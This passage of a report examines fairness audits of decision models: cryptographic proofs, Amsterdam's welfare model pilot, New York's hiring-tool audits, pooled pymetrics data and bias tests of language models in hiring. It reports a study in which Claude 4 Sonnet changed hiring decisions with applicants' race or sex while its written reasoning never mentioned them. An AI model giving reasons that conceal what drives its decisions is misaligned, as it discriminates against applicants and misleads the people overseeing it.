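Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. A competitor that obtained a model's weights, for example, would have the product. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that weights can help attackers and leak information about the training data, so a hospital that disclosed them might break US privacy law. Banks often give examiners and outside reviewers validation data, and sometimes the model itself. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) points out that each recipient is another possible source of a leak. Black-box access also carries risk, because outsiders have used queries to copy models' abilities and extract training data, as Goyal and colleagues note.

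These are good reasons not to hand out copies of a model, but weak reasons to refuse an audit. If outputs are enough to answer the auditor's question, the company can keep its weights secret. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the two sides could bargain, with the company offering more data or computing power in place of access. That exchange would be fair if the auditor wants to measure a gap in selection rates, but not if the auditor wants to detect false answers.

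### Connecting the audited model to the one in use

A company being audited can show the auditor a different model from the one it uses. One safeguard is a commitment, a short string that the company computes from the model file and a secret random number and gives to the auditor before the audit. The string reveals nothing about the model, a property cryptographers call hiding. It is also binding, which means the company can't later produce a different file that matches it.

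A commitment fixes which model the company must show, but does not prove that this model makes the decisions. For that, the auditor can sample live decisions. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe a way to do this without showing the auditor anyone's data:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. When applicants receive a decision, their software sends the auditor a hash of the application and the result.
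3. The auditor later picks decisions at random from each group, and the company must prove that the committed model produces those results from those applications.

A fairly small sample is enough. To change the reported gap in selection rates by 5 points, a company has to falsify at least 2.5% of the decisions in one of the groups. The chance that 200 random checks in that group all miss the false decisions is 0.975²⁰⁰, or 0.6%, whether the company has made 2,000 decisions or two million. In general, if the reported gap is wrong by ε and the auditor checks ν decisions per group, the chance of catching the company is at least

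1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

The guarantee assumes that the company does not invent applicants or collude with them or with the auditor.

Sometimes checking outcomes takes the most work in an audit, as when applicants have to take a work test. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how to shift most of that work to the company. The auditor draws a fresh sample, the company evaluates all of it, and the auditor repeats a few evaluations chosen at random. If the company misreports 5% of the results, 60 repeats will expose at least one false result about 95% of the time.

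The auditor must still collect the whole sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, no exchange of messages with the company can reduce the number of fresh cases needed. If the company's and the auditor's graders honestly disagree about 2% of the tests, the method cannot detect errors of less than about 4 percentage points.

A company that won't release its model can let the auditor test it in a secure environment. This could be a computer at the company's offices or a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps data secret and issues a signed statement of what it ran. Uddin and colleagues note that these environments run at almost normal speed, but the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have broken such protections, for example with the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks on Intel's SGX.

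### How a zero-knowledge proof of fairness works

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The auditor relies on mathematics instead of a hardware manufacturer. Franzese and colleagues' method, applied to the requirement that true positive rates differ by at most 5 points, would work like this:

1. The company commits to the model's weights and threshold, and to the test CVs with their labels and groups.
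2. It runs the model on each CV, commits to the decision and proves that the committed weights produce it.
3. It computes four hidden totals: the qualified applicants in each group (400 and 200), and how many of them the model selects (320 and 160).
4. It proves that |320/400 − 160/200| ≤ 0.05, without revealing the totals.
5. The auditor's software checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

The auditor learns that the gap is at most 5 points, but not its exact size. This could help a company in the EU that is not allowed to show its data on ethnic origin to an outside auditor, though whether a proof would satisfy the rules is a legal question.

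To prove that a computation was done correctly, the software first breaks it into simple steps such as additions and multiplications. Many systems then encode the values as polynomials (such as 3x² + 2x + 1) and turn the claim that every step is correct into an equation between polynomials. Two different polynomials in x whose highest power is d can be equal for at most d values of x. Once the company has committed to its polynomials, the auditor picks a value at random and checks the equation there. If the company got even one multiplication wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a number system with about 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the chance of a false claim passing is negligible. The company also adds random numbers to its answers so that they don't reveal the weights.

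### Current systems

The four systems below prove different things and ran on different computers, so their times are not a ranking.

| Source | What the system proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franzese and colleagues | The gap in selection rates on 45,222 records is within a tolerance | Logistic regression | 157 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | A fairness score calculated from the weights | Network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
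| Zhong and colleagues | Small changes to one input do not change the prediction | Network with 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes |
| Uddin and colleagues | The gap in selection rates on 32,768 mortgage applications | Logistic regression with four features | Under 4 seconds for each of 32 batches |

Proving individual decisions is slow for large networks. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate an average of 9.7 seconds per decision across the audit. According to Zhang and colleagues, the whole audit would take an estimated 115 days, enough time for about a million decisions at that rate.

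Zhang and colleagues' own system calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and summary statistics, such as the difference between the groups' averages for each feature. It is faster because it does not run the model on any records. A proof takes 3.5 seconds for a network with 808,000 parameters and 51 seconds for one with 25 million.

The limit is far too loose. A gap in selection rates cannot exceed 1, but every score Zhang and colleagues report for their test models is above 1. A network with a gap of 0.007 scored 54.8. The researchers recommend using the scores to compare models with the same design and summary statistics. Other comparisons can be badly misleading. A credit model with a gap of 1.4 points scored 301, while a model trained on the COMPAS data had a gap of 25 points but scored only 173. The CV company could not use this score to prove that it meets a 5-point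 tolerance.

Zhong and colleagues prove a property closer to individual fairness, that the model treats nearly identical inputs alike. The auditor can check the proof in 10 seconds. Earlier methods for proving this kind of fairness could handle only about 100 parameters. However, each of Zhong and colleagues' proofs covers only inputs close to a single input and does not limit the gap between groups.

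Uddin and colleagues come closest to what a lender would need. They used real American mortgage applications from 2022, and the gap they proved was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full test data. The same design could also prove calibration error, taking about 15 seconds per batch. But the model is very simple, and the system does not yet include a separate commitment to the model's weights. A company with a similarly small model could start using such proofs now, but a secure environment is currently more practical for a large network.

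### What a proof cannot show

A proof shows that the company calculated correctly from the data it committed to, but not that these data resemble its applicants. The company could choose test CVs on which its model does well. Franzese and colleagues deal with this by also checking the gap on live decisions.

Uddin and colleagues would instead have the bank commit to all its records before a public random number determines which ones enter the test. The examiner would have to fix the date of the draw in advance, because a lenient examiner could otherwise wait for a number that produced a favourable sample. The researchers have not yet built this part. In their experiment, the calculation was correct, but a placeholder code in the mortgage data distorted the measured gap until they found it and published rules for cleaning the data.

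A proof also does not reveal a biased label. The developer of the health program could have proved that its scores were well calibrated for cost, but that proof would not have shown that cost was the wrong label.

A proof also doesn't make a small sample more precise, so the CV company should prove that the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance, not just the measured gap. Uddin and colleagues propose a statistical test, but it puts the burden of proof on the examiner, so a bank with few records would usually pass.

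Some claims about an audit concern people's conduct and cannot be checked by calculation. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that cryptography can confirm that an independent reviewer signed off on a model, but not that the reviewer examined it properly.

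## What happened when fairness rules and audits were put to use

Amsterdam tested and corrected a welfare model before using it on live applications, and found that even a correct measurement on real cases can fail to predict how a model will treat the next applicants.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of investigations and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Officials knew such projects could do serious harm. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused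 nearly 35,000 parents, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam disclosed its code and several versions of its welfare fraud model to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains interviews with the people involved.

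Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of past addresses, but not sex, nationality or age. The team trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The label was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was partly a matter of interpretation. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that unnecessary investigations do harm, so the burden should fall evenly across groups. The table shows the original model's results.

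| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The false positive share is a weaker protection than the false positive rate, because its denominator also includes people whose applications did need investigating. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants were in that group. If the city had brought both false positive shares to 14%, the model would still have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

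In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Those errors, by contrast, affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

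The team then reweighted the training data. It gave investigation-worthy cases less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for the other cases. This almost removed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. The team did not correct for any other characteristic. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in predictive values between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as the impossibility theorems would suggest. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also widened after the correction.

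The City of Amsterdam stated in the public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The residents' objections and the pilot

The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the firm Deloitte, which all approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. After the council's first meetings with the team, the city cut the number of features and dropped age. The council still called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal results by nationality would not guarantee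 equal results for groups such as women with a migration background.

The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but the argument about proportion would still apply, even to a model with no gaps between groups.

The pilot went ahead in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August and that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, while the Pulitzer Center article gives March as the planned start and says a person also reviewed each application. Both report that the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that should have been flagged. They also report that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged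 than other applicants.

De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

The decision put the caseworkers back in charge, and they have their own bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that going back was also a choice and that nobody has corrected the human process. His objection has merit, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases. But the model had failed at its purpose regardless of any gaps between groups, because it led to more investigations without finding errors more reliably.

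### Why the gaps changed in use

The training data differed greatly from the population of welfare applicants. More than half of the past investigations in the data were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. This difference makes the model's scores too high in live use. Suppose that half of the training cases and 5% of live applications need investigating, and that those needing investigation look the same in both groups. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27 in the training data. In live use, these odds are multiplied by 0.05/0.95, which gives 0.067, or a probability of 6%. The model would flag people with only a 6% chance of needing an investigation. Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was too low, and that raising it would have been easy.

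The reversed gaps are harder to explain. Reweighting bases its correction on the relation between nationality and label in the training data. If that relation is weaker among live applicants, the correction is too large, and the model wrongly flags too many Dutch nationals. This would explain the reversal by nationality, but not directly the one by sex, since the team did not correct for sex.

Chance may partly explain why the model wrongly flagged a 22% higher share of women than men. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, it wrongly flagged 18.3% of the women, and the gap of 3.3 percentage points is smaller than its margin of error of 3.6 points. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be 6.6 points, too large to attribute to chance alone given a margin of error of 4.6 points. In either case, 1,600 applications were too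 few to establish that the gaps were small, as de Koning would have needed to do.

### New York City's bias audits

Amsterdam tested its model by choice, but New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to have certain hiring and promotion tools audited. The law took effect in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers may not use such a tool unless it has been audited and they have given the required notices. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website.

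The audit must report the selection rate and the selection-rate ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the CV company could publish its ratio of 0.63 and comply without changing anything, although other discrimination law would still apply.

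The median can be far from the threshold an employer uses. With the three-score model, the median score is 0.1, so 45% of group A and 20% of group B score above it, a ratio of 0.44. An employer that reads only CVs with a score of 0.9 selects 30% of A and 5% of B, a ratio of 0.17, but its audit would still report 0.44.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including those made by a person. Two companies using the same model may therefore differ in whether they need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

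To measure what job seekers could find, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York jobs open | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without New York jobs open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. A company that posts nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether the company broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have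 missed notices sent to applicants later.

Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. (The paper puts the share above 0.8 at 96%, but these counts make it 98%.) In interviews for a companion study, auditors reported that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients paid for an audit but didn't post it. Publishing a low ratio gives opponents evidence for a discrimination suit, while the city's penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day depend on someone complaining. Selective publication is therefore likely, though the posted audits alone can't prove it.

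### What the posted audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection, all 116 audits that could be found up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks less favourable than Wright and colleagues' result partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. An audit can report as many as 23 ratios (two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations), so it is much more likely to contain at least one low ratio than a ratio picked at random is to be low. In small groups, a low ratio can also arise by chance.

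The more serious problem is what went into the calculations:

- **Missing groups.** In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several of them this was true of far more applicants than not.
- **Artificial data.** The law allows test data if there are too few real cases, and 16% of the reports used them. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can reveal nothing about the tool.
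- **Pooled data.** An auditor may combine records from many employers and jobs. An employer can then post an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring.
- **Wrong arithmetic.** In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which means the auditor had not compared that group with the one selected most often.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing records could change the results. If everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Even in that case, a published ratio just above 0.8 would be weak evidence of compliance with the four-fifths rule.

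### The Comptroller's review and what followed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the city had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Wright and colleagues had described the same gap in public knowledge.

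Figures reported by N'dure, a writer on employment compliance, suggest that the city also missed problems it could have found. The city had identified one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools went to the wrong place, which is a serious fault because the system relies on complaints.

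The city promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it has an interest in employers expecting stricter enforcement, but there are other signs that enforcement will become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The City Council also held a hearing on ten AI proposals in October 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that several would require compliance with standards nobody had yet written (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). More inspectors could find employers that failed to post a required audit, but they would not make an audit based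 on pooled or artificial data more informative.

### How pooled results hide gaps

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, shows how much pooling can conceal. It uses records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, and a person was unlikely to read applications that had not received one.

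Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had reached the same conclusion from pooled figures. But US guidelines assess each job separately, so researchers in the later study looked for positions where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They corrected for the number of positions tested and left out groups with fewer than 30 applicants of known race.

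| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough applicants to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of these with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because some of the affected positions attracted many applicants. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to an affected position, but 26% is the share of applications. The share of applicants was 30.7%.

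Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead researchers, explained the effect to Dunham with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The numbers below are invented to illustrate her example.

| Job | Selected from A | Selected from B | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67, A lower |
| Finance | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67, B lower |
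| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

Neither job would meet the four-fifths rule, yet the pooled ratio is 1. Bana says the researchers found roughly this pattern. Their figures suggest that dilution also mattered, because only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants. For example, if a model selects half of each group for nine jobs, but half of A and a quarter of B for a tenth job of the same size, the pooled ratio is 0.95 even though no job favours B.

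Testing each job separately is less precise than pooling them. The average position in the study had about 90 Black and 340 white applicants of known race, so a gap had to reach about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant. An auditor should report both the separate and pooled results, since pooling can reveal a small gap that exists in every job.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that New York City's guidance may conflict with testing by position, because its worked example appears to merge data from different jobs and employers. Their evidence is limited to one vendor, pymetrics, which used games rather than CVs, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race. They also could not tell how good the applicants were, whom the employers finally hired or whether a less discriminatory model was available. The results therefore justify an investigation but do not prove that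 any employer broke the law. They are still striking because pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model before release.

The same data showed a harm that comparing groups would not detect. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. Applicants' game results were stored and reused for 330 days, so someone who scored poorly with one model was likely to score poorly with the next.

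### Facebook's job adverts

An audit of applicants also misses people who never learned of the job. The Dutch and French findings against Facebook, which showed adverts for mechanics almost entirely to men, followed tests by the campaign group Global Witness. Napolitano points out that the case came to light only because an outside organisation investigated. Meta defended its system by comparing it to a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. The comparison is weak because anyone can buy a sports magazine, but a woman who is never shown an advert on Facebook doesn't know what she has missed.

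### The case for requiring audits

In each case, the reassuring figure was measured on a different group of people from the one the decisions affected. Amsterdam corrected its model using past investigations, then applied it to new applicants. New York's audits can cover other employers' applicants, and the pooled pymetrics figures covered everyone who applied anywhere. Critics can fairly conclude that such audits give false reassurance. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective can certify an unequal policy. The Participation Council's main complaint was about the objective.

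Many organisations do not check their models for bias unless they are required to. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Despite its faults, New York's law produced 116 public audits that outsiders could criticise. It also changed the conduct of at least one employer, which told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city.

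Voluntary openness is also easily discouraged. Pymetrics gave the Stanford team its data under an agreement that did not let it veto the research, and the researchers worry that their findings will deter other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU has done for very large online platforms. A company that volunteers its data or publishes an honest audit currently takes a legal risk that its competitors avoid by disclosing nothing. Only a disclosure requirement that applies to every company, with inspections, would remove that advantage.

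Several faults in New York's audits have simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public register in a standard format, with the tool's version and the dates of the data, and keep old audits available. A better law would also require results for each job at the threshold the employer actually uses, and would define which tools it covers regardless of how much weight employers say they give them.

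## Applying the requirements to language models

A language model learns from huge amounts of text and answers written requests, called prompts. If an employer gives it a job advert and a CV and asks for a score or a yes or no, the answer is a decision about a person. The employer can measure such decisions by group and against a label, as it would any other model's. The same language model can also advise an applicant on what salary to ask for, draft a reference or answer a manager's question about employment law. These answers often contain no single decision and have no correct label, and the group of the person asking may be unknown, so the fairness formulas cannot be applied.

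### Paired testing

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same CV twice, changing only the name or another signal of group membership, and compares the decisions. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to real employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied it to 14 language models, using 6,006 American job adverts with four pairs of CVs each, or 24,024 pairs per model. One CV in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and the model decided whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

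GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, made the same decision about both CVs in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White name, and in 443 only the Black name. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this. It uses only the pairs with different decisions, which should split about evenly if names make no difference:

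(|953 − 443| − 1)²/(953 + 443) = 186

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance one time in 20. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because the two CVs are otherwise identical. With 1,000 pairs and the same share of differing decisions, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 4 for two separate groups of 1,000 applicants.

A paired test measures only how the model responds to the signal that the auditor changes. The CV model from the earlier sections selects 38% of group A and 24% of group B, but if it ignores names, swapping them would change none of its decisions. The test also uses no labels, so it gives no error rates, and a company still needs the confusion tables.

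Names are a crude signal, too. *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out that they also suggest social class, and its name-based tests leave out disability, age and national origin. Removing names does not reliably hide ethnicity, since *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites evidence that subtler cultural markers can reveal it in anonymised résumés.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four signals of a user's race: names, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement. They sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. Changing the type of signal altered the answers more than changing the race it indicated. With names, Black and White users got nearly the same answers on average, while dialect and explicit statements often produced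 a gap. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 gave Black users more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable ones with others. An auditor who tests only names could therefore miss a gap or get its direction wrong.

### Hiring experiments and why they disagree

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, models from 2024 or later either treated White and Black names about equally or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men by 1.9 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations, but their older generation consists of a single model. Their finding about newer models is better supported because it covers models from eight developers.

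Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 points. However, they used only 12 invented profiles for each task and very short prompts.

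More detailed prompts can produce much larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models with prompts that combined real résumés with a company's name, location and description of its culture. Interview rates differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

Salary estimates can instead favour men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested five older models on 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of this gap comes from wording, because the versions described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three-fifths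 of the gap. A model could therefore favour women for interviews and men for pay, and an audit of either output alone would miss the opposite bias in the other.

There is less evidence from other countries. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one Indian study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often and another that found no significant effect of caste, sex or region.

Unstable scores can also hide differences between groups. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs seven times each, with nothing changed between runs. On average, a run left out 30% of the five-person shortlist with GPT-6 Luna and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither model's scores differed significantly by sex, ethnicity or origin, but changes of this size could mask a small bias. JEV, a commercial model that returns scores without writing text,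 changed only 3% of its shortlists. Because JEV was more stable, the researchers could detect tiny differences between groups, of up to 0.37 points on a 100-point scale.

The same experiment raises a more basic doubt about whether these models can identify suitable candidates. On a data set of CVs already labelled as suitable or unsuitable, JEV and the two GPT-6 models scored a suitable CV above an unsuitable one only 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A US employer whose selection rates differed between groups would find it hard to defend such weak predictions as job-related.

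### Instructions and internal edits

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the gaps almost disappeared. When the researchers added details about Meta, even with the same instructions, gaps of 6 to 9 points between Black and White candidates appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

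Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or sex changed. Neither race nor sex appeared in its written reasoning for any of them. A recruiter who checks only whether the stated reasons sound neutral would approve all of these decisions.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads a CV, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, v. The edit works as follows:

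1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and average each layer's numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result, which gives a direction u that tracks race in that layer.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along this direction.
4. For every new CV, move the layer's numbers to the midpoint and leave everything else unchanged:

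v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the CV's position along the direction. If CVs with White names average 3 and CVs with Black names average 1, b is 2. The edit then places every CV at 2, whether it started at 3.4 or 0.8.

In four open models, this edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The edit doesn't require knowing a new applicant's group, which makes it easier to defend in the US than separate thresholds. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models lack. It also leaves gaps that come from qualifications or other features, so a selection-rate ratio of 0.63 might barely change.

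### Comparison with conventional models

Companies that hold applicants' details in a table can train a conventional model instead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared the two approaches on data about income, reoffending and credit. They tested eight conventional methods for reducing bias and eight that choose or alter the 16 examples in a language model's prompt. They also tried fine-tuning, which trains the language model further on all the training records. The table shows their results for race in the COMPAS data, with gaps in percentage points.

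| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, uncorrected | 64.6% | 29 | 24 |
| Conventional models, average of eight corrections | 64.0% | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 64.3% | 61 | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of eight ways of using examples | 59.0% | 39 | 49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 67.5% | 43 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on corrected data, average of three methods | 64.0% | 14 | 12 |

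Selection here means a prediction that the person will not reoffend. Across all six combinations of task and protected attribute, the corrected conventional models had a gap in selection rates about half as large as the prompted language model's, and were 11% more accurate. The conclusion also held for newer models. On the income data, conventional methods significantly outperformed GPT-5 and three other advanced models in 46 of 56 comparisons.

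Fine-tuning on corrected data brought the language models close to the conventional ones, but some of the gains have little value. On the income data, one correction cut GPT-4o-mini's gap in selection rates between women and men from 17 percentage points to 2, but accuracy fell from 87% to 79%, and predicting a low income for everyone would already be 76% accurate.

Earlier studies had reported better results for prompting, and Li and colleagues attribute much of this to artificial test sets with equal numbers of each group and label. Such a test set can hide a gap in selection rates. If half of the applicants in each group were qualified, the CV model would select 45% of both groups, and its 14-point gap would vanish without any change to the model. When the researchers used realistic proportions instead, the language models' average gap in selection rates more than doubled.

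Adjusting the final decisions is another possibility, but Li and colleagues tested it only on conventional models. On the COMPAS data, one method cut the gap in true positive rates from 24 points to 2 and lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 60.5%. A company could apply the same calculation to a language model's scores, but Ul Haq and colleagues found many ties in those scores, so more decisions would depend on a lottery. The US ban on group-specific cutoffs in employment tests would still apply.

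For tabular data, then, a conventional model is the better starting point, and the team can train it under a fairness constraint. The comparison does not cover free text such as CVs, where language models are more useful.

### When the model writes or advises

Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that the established fairness frameworks do not carry over to general-purpose language models. Each framework fails for a different reason:

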